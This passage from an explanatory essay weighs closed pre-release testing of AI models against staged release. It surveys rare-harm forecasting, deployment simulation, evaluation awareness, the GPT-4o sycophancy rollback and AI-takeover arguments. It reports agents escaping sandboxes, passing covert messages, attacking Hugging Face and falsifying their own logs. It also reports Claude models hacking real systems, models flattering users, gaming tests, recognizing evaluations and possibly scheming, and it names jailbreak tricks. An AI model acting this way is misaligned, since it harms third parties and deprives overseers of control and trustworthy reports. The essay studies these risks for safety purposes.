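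Deliberately testing for rare harms is the best reply to the claim that private testing cannot deal with them. A request for help with a weapon may be extremely rare in ordinary traffic, but a skilled tester can make one in every test. The method works less well for accidents, since a tester cannot target a failure that nobody has imagined.

### Forecasting from the worst outputs

A developer can also get more information from each test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that the model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the hundredth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did. Their paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which was led from Anthropic, calls this the request's elicitation probability.

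Most of the danger comes from the few requests most likely to produce a harmful response, and larger samples contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues converted each request's probability of producing such a response, p, into a score, −log(−log p). Under extreme value theory, the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended it to the number of requests expected after release.

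To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how likely the most effective request in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the information. Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86 percent when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000.

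The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. But the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were badly wrong.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses other answers that give the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

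The method avoids the limit on clean results by using more than a count of failures, but it depends on the pattern in the test continuing. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, while going from a thousand tests to a billion uses requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. Their test requests and later requests also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change tactics. A line fitted through the ten worst results will not reveal a fault whose trigger is unlike anything in the test.

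Other researchers have tried to measure very small probabilities directly. Ordinary sampling can't do this, because it will almost always return zero whether the true probability is one in ten billion or ten billion times smaller (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling instead. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. This takes far fewer samples, but it estimates the risk for a given request, so testers still have to choose the requests.

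### Replaying past conversations

For more common faults, developers can now make fairly good predictions before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last response, has the new model write a replacement, and uses automated graders to count the faults. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its predictions with what happened after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

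In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that, among faults whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right. However, across all 20 kinds of fault in GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that fault rates would stay the same as in the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking," in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

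OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a run of one million.

The method strengthens the case for testing before release, but it depends on conversations from earlier releases. A company that had never released anything would have to use conversations from another source. OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 95 percent of the predictions came within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but not to certify that a serious harm is rare enough for release.

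### Which harms private testing can rule out

A few hundred to a few thousand well-chosen tests can rule out harms that would appear in one of every hundred or thousand conversations. These could include stereotyped answers, false claims about using a tool, or compliance with simple requests that the model should refuse. With automated grading and realistic conversations, a large developer can look for faults that occur in as few as about one in 100,000 conversations. Developers have little excuse for leaving the public to discover faults this common.

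Below that rate, severity matters more. A developer may reasonably accept an odd or rude answer in one of every million conversations, but advice that endangers someone's life is much harder to accept at the same rate, which could mean a thousand cases a day on the largest services. Ordinary testing will probably miss such a failure if it occurs only with an unusual user, a long conversation or a strange combination of tools.

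Deliberate misuse has to be judged differently, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Nobody has good figures for how often models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so Kaur did not claim that such help is too rare to test for. A developer could learn more about these harms from a few skilled attack campaigns, first tried on a model known to be dangerous, than from 100,000 routine prompts. This is a good reason to delay a release until the campaigns are finished.

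Accidents that are both rare and unforeseen are the hardest for closed development to catch. Testers do not know where to look for them, and random tests are unlikely to trigger them. Developers will mostly learn about them from people using the model, if someone notices the harm and reports it.

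## Why a model behaves differently in tests and in public use

The rule of three and the methods built on it depend on two assumptions, that test prompts resemble what people will ask after release and that the model responds to both in the same way. Neither assumption holds very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

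Bengio and colleagues gave three reasons why models behave differently in tests and in public use. First, many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, since a model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Second, good test scores carry over poorly to real use. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. Bengio and colleagues also thought that reliable testing had become harder since January 2025, partly because more models can now distinguish a test from real use.

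Bengio and colleagues give the example of language models that researchers trained to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues took this to imply that some harms surface only after release. But the researchers found these errors by testing for them, so the example mainly shows that the standard benchmarks were the wrong tests. Some of the evaluation gap comes from poor tests that developers could improve before release, and the rest from conditions that are hard to reproduce in private.

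### Uses that nobody tested

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which AI systems did well on standard measures but performed poorly in use. Coding assistants scored highly on tests of whether their programs work, but nearly 40 percent of their solutions contained security vulnerabilities. A widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, which is not a generative model, did well in its developer's validation. In use, it missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 percent of patients.

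Because Mondal and Bhardwaj collected known failures, their cases do not show how common such failures are. Testing could in principle have caught most of them, for example by checking the code for security flaws or trying the sepsis system in more hospitals. Averages made the problems easier to overlook, since a high overall score can hide very poor results for one group of patients or students.

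It is harder to test for a use that does not exist yet. In 2025, OpenAI found that many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. People developed the habit by using earlier versions. A company that kept every version private would have no such users to learn from, and its testers would have to guess how people would come to use the product.

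### Users who change tactics

People who want a model to misbehave can study its refusals and try something else. Bengio and colleagues describe several tricks that have worked: putting a harmful request in the past tense, writing it in a language that was uncommon in the training data, or breaking it into smaller steps that each look harmless. A developer can add each known trick to its tests, but the next attacker will then try a different one. Red-teamers imitate this process with fewer people and less time than the public has, and once one person outside finds a method that works, others can copy it.

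The behavior of ordinary users also changes over time. Williams and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models produced various faults from week to week. The rate of a typical fault varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, so users did not cause all of the variation. But a fault rate measured before release can go out of date within weeks, even if the model's weights stay the same.

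### Harms that build up

Most tests judge a single response or a short task. Some harms develop over weeks or months, without any single response that a grader would mark as harmful. Mondal and Bhardwaj give the example of students who finish more exercises with an AI system's help but remember less afterward, even though each of the system's answers may have been excellent.

They propose measuring the person instead of the output. For a given user, goal and setting, they define a system's utility as

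U = C_after − C_before

where C is a list of measurements of what the person can do, such as making good decisions or remembering what they studied. The later measurement can include a test without the AI system, and researchers should report the results separately for different groups.

A developer could do this without releasing the model to the public by recruiting volunteers and following them, as a drug maker does in a trial. Such a study takes months, however, and will miss harms that affect few people. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness and withdrawal. A few hundred volunteers might include only a handful of such people, and researchers would struggle to tell whether the app had caused the change.

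### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own good. The updated model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a Bloomberg example repeated in the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger.

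The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for responses like those users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks:

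- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally gave good results, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, raised concerns about its tone and style. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.
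- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI then relied on the favorable numbers despite the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

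The public exposed in a weekend a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and because OpenAI hosted the model, it was able to reverse the mistake almost as fast. But the fault was foreseeable. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A test for sycophancy, or another week spent investigating the testers' unease, might well have stopped the update. Barrett and Hendrix could reasonably cite this case to argue for more work in the lab.

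The small trial is more awkward for supporters of staged release. OpenAI first showed the update to a limited group, and the result made the company more confident in a faulty model, because the trial measured approval and the model's fault was that it pursued approval too much. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its user forum, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

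OpenAI's remedies included both more private testing and more exposure to users. It added tests for sycophancy, said it would block a launch over poor behavior even when the evidence was only qualitative, and planned an early phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

### Models that recognize a test

The GPT-4o tests failed because they measured the wrong things. A test can also measure the right thing and fail because the model recognizes it as a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its good behavior there is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

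Models are now good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models read records of AI systems at work and estimate the probability that each record came from a test. A model's score was the chance that it would give a randomly chosen test record a higher probability than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and frontier models also did well above chance.

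Williams and colleagues got a starker result when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py."

In tests designed to catch scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote in its reasoning, without being asked, that it was being tested. It did so in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also measured what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or oversee it instead of just about the task. They found it in 62 to 76 percent of samples from these tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations.

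Developers and outside testers have already had to discard results because of this. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, Anthropic ran scenarios meant to draw the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company withheld the full results because the model's responses often mentioned that the scenarios looked like tests, and it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined, for the same reason, to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends).

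In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far found only modest effects on the model's behavior.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an OpenAI agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. The tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were, although it would be natural to assume that awareness of being tested makes a model look safer.

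Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test made a large difference, with correct and incorrect purposes shifting the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. An agent that treats a safety test as a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would heed on a real job.

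This weakens the suspicion that models generally behave better when they are being tested. It does not make the tests more trustworthy, because a developer still cannot tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A safe model would get Astra's score, but so would an unsafe one that recognized the test and its purpose. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

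A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low," citing uncertainty after recent incidents of this kind.

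### Simulating a release

The best answer to these problems so far is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, the method from the last section in which a new model rewrites the final response in recent conversations. Because real users wrote the prompts, the method also addresses unforeseen uses and evaluation awareness. Besides counting known faults, OpenAI automatically searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior not recorded before and writes a fixed grading instruction for each. After release, it applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model to check its forecasts.

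The conversations came from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of fault. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others involved dishonesty.

At its best, the simulation predicted the right direction of change in 92 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, but that result covers only the 13 comparisons in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 comparisons and the difficult prompts in 16.

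The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of fault and release. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are hundreds of times more common than others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will rank them roughly correctly. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates from GPT-5.2.

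The simulation did not beat that "no change" forecast overall, partly because many rates barely moved between the two models. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts.

| Fault | Rate in GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
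|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, false claims about tools were about to triple, and a developer with this forecast could have looked for the cause before launch. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a fall when the rate actually rose, and its forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

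To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live service. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimated that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the live service. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what the public will do.

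The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence somewhat. OpenAI registered its first predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, but it improved the simulation after the launch and filed new ones. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the new forecasts were still blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

GPT-5.2 showed evaluation awareness in simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, by all three measures that Williams and colleagues used. In ordinary tests, the rates were often hundreds of times higher. OpenAI established only in retrospect that the automated search would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

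Harms that develop slowly remain difficult to predict. The simulation generates one response at a time, so it cannot show how a user and a new model would influence each other over many weeks. It underestimated emotional reliance by a factor of three. The single-response design may not be the cause, since early experiments with longer exchanges brought no meaningful improvement, but those exchanges were also simulated.

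Agents pose a different problem because they act on files, websites and other systems outside the conversation. If OpenAI tested an unreleased agent on live systems, the agent could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and gave that model the original records, a copy of the code and read-only access to network services. They tested this on work that OpenAI's employees had done with its coding agent. When a model tried to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, the simulated record was chosen 11.6 percent of the time. OpenAI has since used simulations of its employees' coding work to forecast misaligned behavior in GPT-6 Astra.

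### Why simulation favors a series of releases

Because deployment simulation needs conversations with a model that is already public, it works best for a developer that releases models often, with small changes each time. Williams and colleagues suspected that the most recent conversations give the best forecasts, and warned against assuming that the method will remain reliable when a model gains substantially new capabilities.

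If a company released a model after several years of closed development, any conversations it had from its own users would be years old. They would show what people asked of a much weaker system, and nobody would yet have tried to use the new model's additional abilities.

Such a company could use conversations from elsewhere, such as the WildChat collection from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outside auditor usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, but the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from 2.5 to 3.1 when that reasoning was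 hidden from the graders, and the difference could have been due to chance.

Public data is therefore a usable substitute for ordinary chat, although it exists only because somebody released a chatbot. A developer working in private could also record how its own staff use the model, as OpenAI did with its coding agent. Those records would show realistically how programmers at an AI company use it, but very little about how teenagers, patients or fraudsters would.

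### The first system that could seize power

Every method in this section uses a model's behavior in one setting to predict its behavior in another. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that this must fail in the most important case, superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

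The argument divides the future into two periods. In the first, no AI can overpower humanity, because it is too weak or its developers have successfully confined it. If it misbehaves, the developers can correct it and try again. In the second, an AI exists that would succeed in overpowering humanity if it tried. Developers can test their safety methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work the first time in the second, because nobody would be able to fix a failure.

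Tests in the first period cannot establish that a model is safe, because good behavior there has more than one explanation. The model might have goals that are safe at any level of power. It might have dangerous goals but behave well because acting on them would fail. Or its goals might cause no trouble until it has options it never had in the laboratory, in which case there would be no deception to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but often cannot repair in space.

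More tests would not help, because sample size is not the problem. An early public release would not help either, because a billion conversations with a weaker model also belong to the first period. The argument therefore counts against iterative deployment as much as against closed development. Yudkowsky and Soares instead called for an international halt to the development of such systems.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt, but said they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can study how deception arises in weaker models and which training methods reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares can correctly reply that such lessons remain untested until the critical attempt, but some space probes work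 even though they can't be tested in real mission conditions before launch.

If abilities grow gradually, the first model able to seize power will resemble a predecessor that fell just short, so evidence about the predecessor should be somewhat useful. OpenAI's forecasts carried over reasonably well from one GPT-5 model to the next. But a small gain in ability can create a new option, such as escaping from the developer's servers, and the model's behavior could then change sharply even if the model had changed very little.

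Testers can also stage a false opportunity to misbehave, such as by leaving what looks like an unguarded password where an agent will find it. If a model declines many convincing opportunities, that is evidence about its goals. But making them convincing is hard, given how easily GPT-5.2 recognized ordinary tests. The success of simulated tools suggests that developers can fake routine office work. It is less clear that they could fake a chance to take over the world well enough to fool a system more intelligent than they are.

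In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed another approach, which is to assume that a model is hostile and test whether it could get past the developer's safeguards. In their experiments, a stronger model wrote code and tried to hide flaws in it, and a weaker, trusted model tried to catch them with limited help from human reviewers. If the safeguards hold against a determined attempt, the developer can use the model without knowing its goals. This could make the first period longer and safer, and give developers time to study how models form goals. The tests cannot show that a model will behave well once it can defeat the safeguards.

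## Risks while the model is still inside the company

Thorough testing takes weeks or months. During that time, closed development protects the public only if outsiders can't reach the model and the model can't reach outside systems. In 2026, both kinds of barrier failed at leading companies. Companies also rarely leave a finished model idle during testing, and the work they give it creates other risks.

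### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, because of the model's hacking ability, offered it only to selected organizations for defensive work. A handful of people in a private chat group started using it the same day. According to Bloomberg's account, summarized in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was hosted. The members reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for cyberattacks.

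Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor.

Nobody reported that the weights had leaked, so this was a milder failure than the LLaMA leak of 2023. The group was using the model on a server, so Anthropic could cut off its access, but only once it knew about it. According to Bloomberg, the group still had access two weeks later.

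Anthropic had given Mythos to about a dozen named partners and some 40 other organizations. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at these companies could probably use it and that a leak "was bound to happen." OpenAI had noticed the same problem with its GPT-2 partners in 2019, when it had only four. Lindner also concluded that China must already have Mythos, but that was a guess, since a lapse at one vendor does not show that a foreign government gained access.

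### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they found ways to do both. Some left notes for other agents in a service that the sandboxes shared, using it as a message board.

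OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. One team saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The security team rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and then restarted the evaluations. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

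By July 8 the agents had a new message board. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

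The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of one cluster of computers in OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation on July 19, after another security alert and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion.

Nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack. The company had given the agents a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the exercise was scored, and that they recognized this as unethical and outside the scope of their task. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's grader did not run the check they were trying to get around.

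The agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool an automated scorer, not a person. Still, a developer that keeps a model closed relies on such records to learn what the model has done. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

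### Four cases involving Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. In all four, an outside partner's supposedly offline simulation was connected to the internet by mistake.

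| Model | What it did | Whether it recognized that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data | Yes, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise |
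| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, late in the run, and it then stopped |

Anthropic tried to contact the first three victim organizations, and the two it reached had not detected the activity either. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

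In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and made it clearer to it that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged the possible harm more often but usually continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. The internal research model stopped in the original run, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

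Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercise. But it had not learned from its usual pre-release audits that misbehavior this serious was likely. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated.

### The risk of testing without safeguards

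Claude went through an opening that people had left by mistake. A developer can prevent this kind of failure by checking the connections before each test. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, which is harder to prevent because the barriers must hold against a skilled attacker with days to work on them.

In their tests, both companies ran the models with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three cases it studied in depth, so in this respect the public product was better protected than the models in the laboratory.

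This is a problem for closed development, which depends on thorough testing. Testers need many runs, realistic targets and few safeguards to find out whether a model is dangerous, and each of these makes an accident more likely or more serious. In six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500, the testing itself caused harm because a model broke into real systems. A failure that rare would probably not appear in a few thousand tests.

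Earlier release would not have prevented these incidents. A developer that releases its models quickly still has to test them for hacking ability, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of its incident. The damage was limited, and neither company reported that weights had escaped. The incidents are best read as evidence that a model must be guarded at least as closely before release as after. METR had warned companies of this a year and a half earlier, but they had been slow to act.

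### METR's argument against relying on a test before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* challenged the habit of concentrating safety checks on the moment of release. Crash tests and clinical trials come before sale because the buyer or patient bears most of the risk. A car that fails its crash test can sit in the factory without hurting anyone. METR gave three reasons why a powerful AI model is different:

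- Criminals or foreign governments could steal the weights.
- Employees could misuse the model, and if testing comes after internal use has begun, it comes too late to prevent this.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. This could happen while the company is using the model or even during training.

Theft is the hardest of these risks to reverse. A company can end public misuse by withdrawing a model, and internal misuse by locking out its staff, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. A company that keeps a model closed for a year therefore has to protect it throughout that time.

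The incidents of 2026 partly support METR's third concern. OpenAI's agents acted on their own in ways nobody wanted, during both training and testing. However, they were trying to pass an exercise, which is different from having a lasting goal of their own. There is less evidence about employees. The closest case is the contractor, not on Anthropic's staff, who reportedly helped the chat group access Mythos.

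METR called testing before release probably necessary but insufficient. It wanted companies to test earlier as well, at the latest before many employees start using a model, to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to secure the weights of existing models before building more powerful ones. METR compared AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens, who have to meet strict security rules long before anyone uses their results. This comparison fits the period before release better than the drug trial does, because a pathogen can harm the public without ever going on sale.

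METR also objected to secrecy, because a company that develops a model in private may put the public at risk without people's knowledge or consent. It asked companies to publish their rules for using models internally and to disclose dangerous abilities responsibly, even in unreleased models. METR accepted that openness sometimes weakens security, so it did not ask companies to publish everything.

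### How companies use models they have not released

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examined internal deployment in more detail. This stage can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, and kept Voice Engine private for over a year after finishing it in late 2022. Safe Superintelligence's business plan would presumably keep every model before its first product inside the company.

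An internal model can have weaker safeguards than the public version. Developers often experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards can also make a model less useful, so a company has a reason to relax them for its own engineers. It also has less reason to worry about its reputation with customers, because they never see the internal version.

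The model may also have wider permissions, because it needs computing power, internal documents and access to the company's code to help with research. It might be able to change the training data for its successor, or even the software that is supposed to monitor it. Stix and colleagues pointed out that engineers usually review code written by AI, but a fast enough model could produce more than they have time to check.

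Companies also have to decide who may use the model. If the whole company has access, many people can leak or misuse it. If only a few executives have access, a leak is less likely, but fewer people can notice abuse and object.

Stix and colleagues were most concerned about companies using their models for AI research. A model that can write code and run experiments helps build a better model, which then does a larger share of the work on the next one. People understand less of the process each time. If one of these models is scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), it could influence its successors before anyone found out. Even if the models follow instructions, a company with the equivalent of millions of AI researchers could gain great economic and political power while the public and the government knew little about it.

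Stix and colleagues acknowledged that very little information about internal use was public, so much of their account describes what companies could do rather than what they were doing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has since examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge.

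The words "plausibly" and "minimal" make this a cautious finding, but OpenAI's agents did something similar within months. They ran a shared project that nobody had authorized, although they did so inside tests that OpenAI had started.

### The argument against delaying release alone

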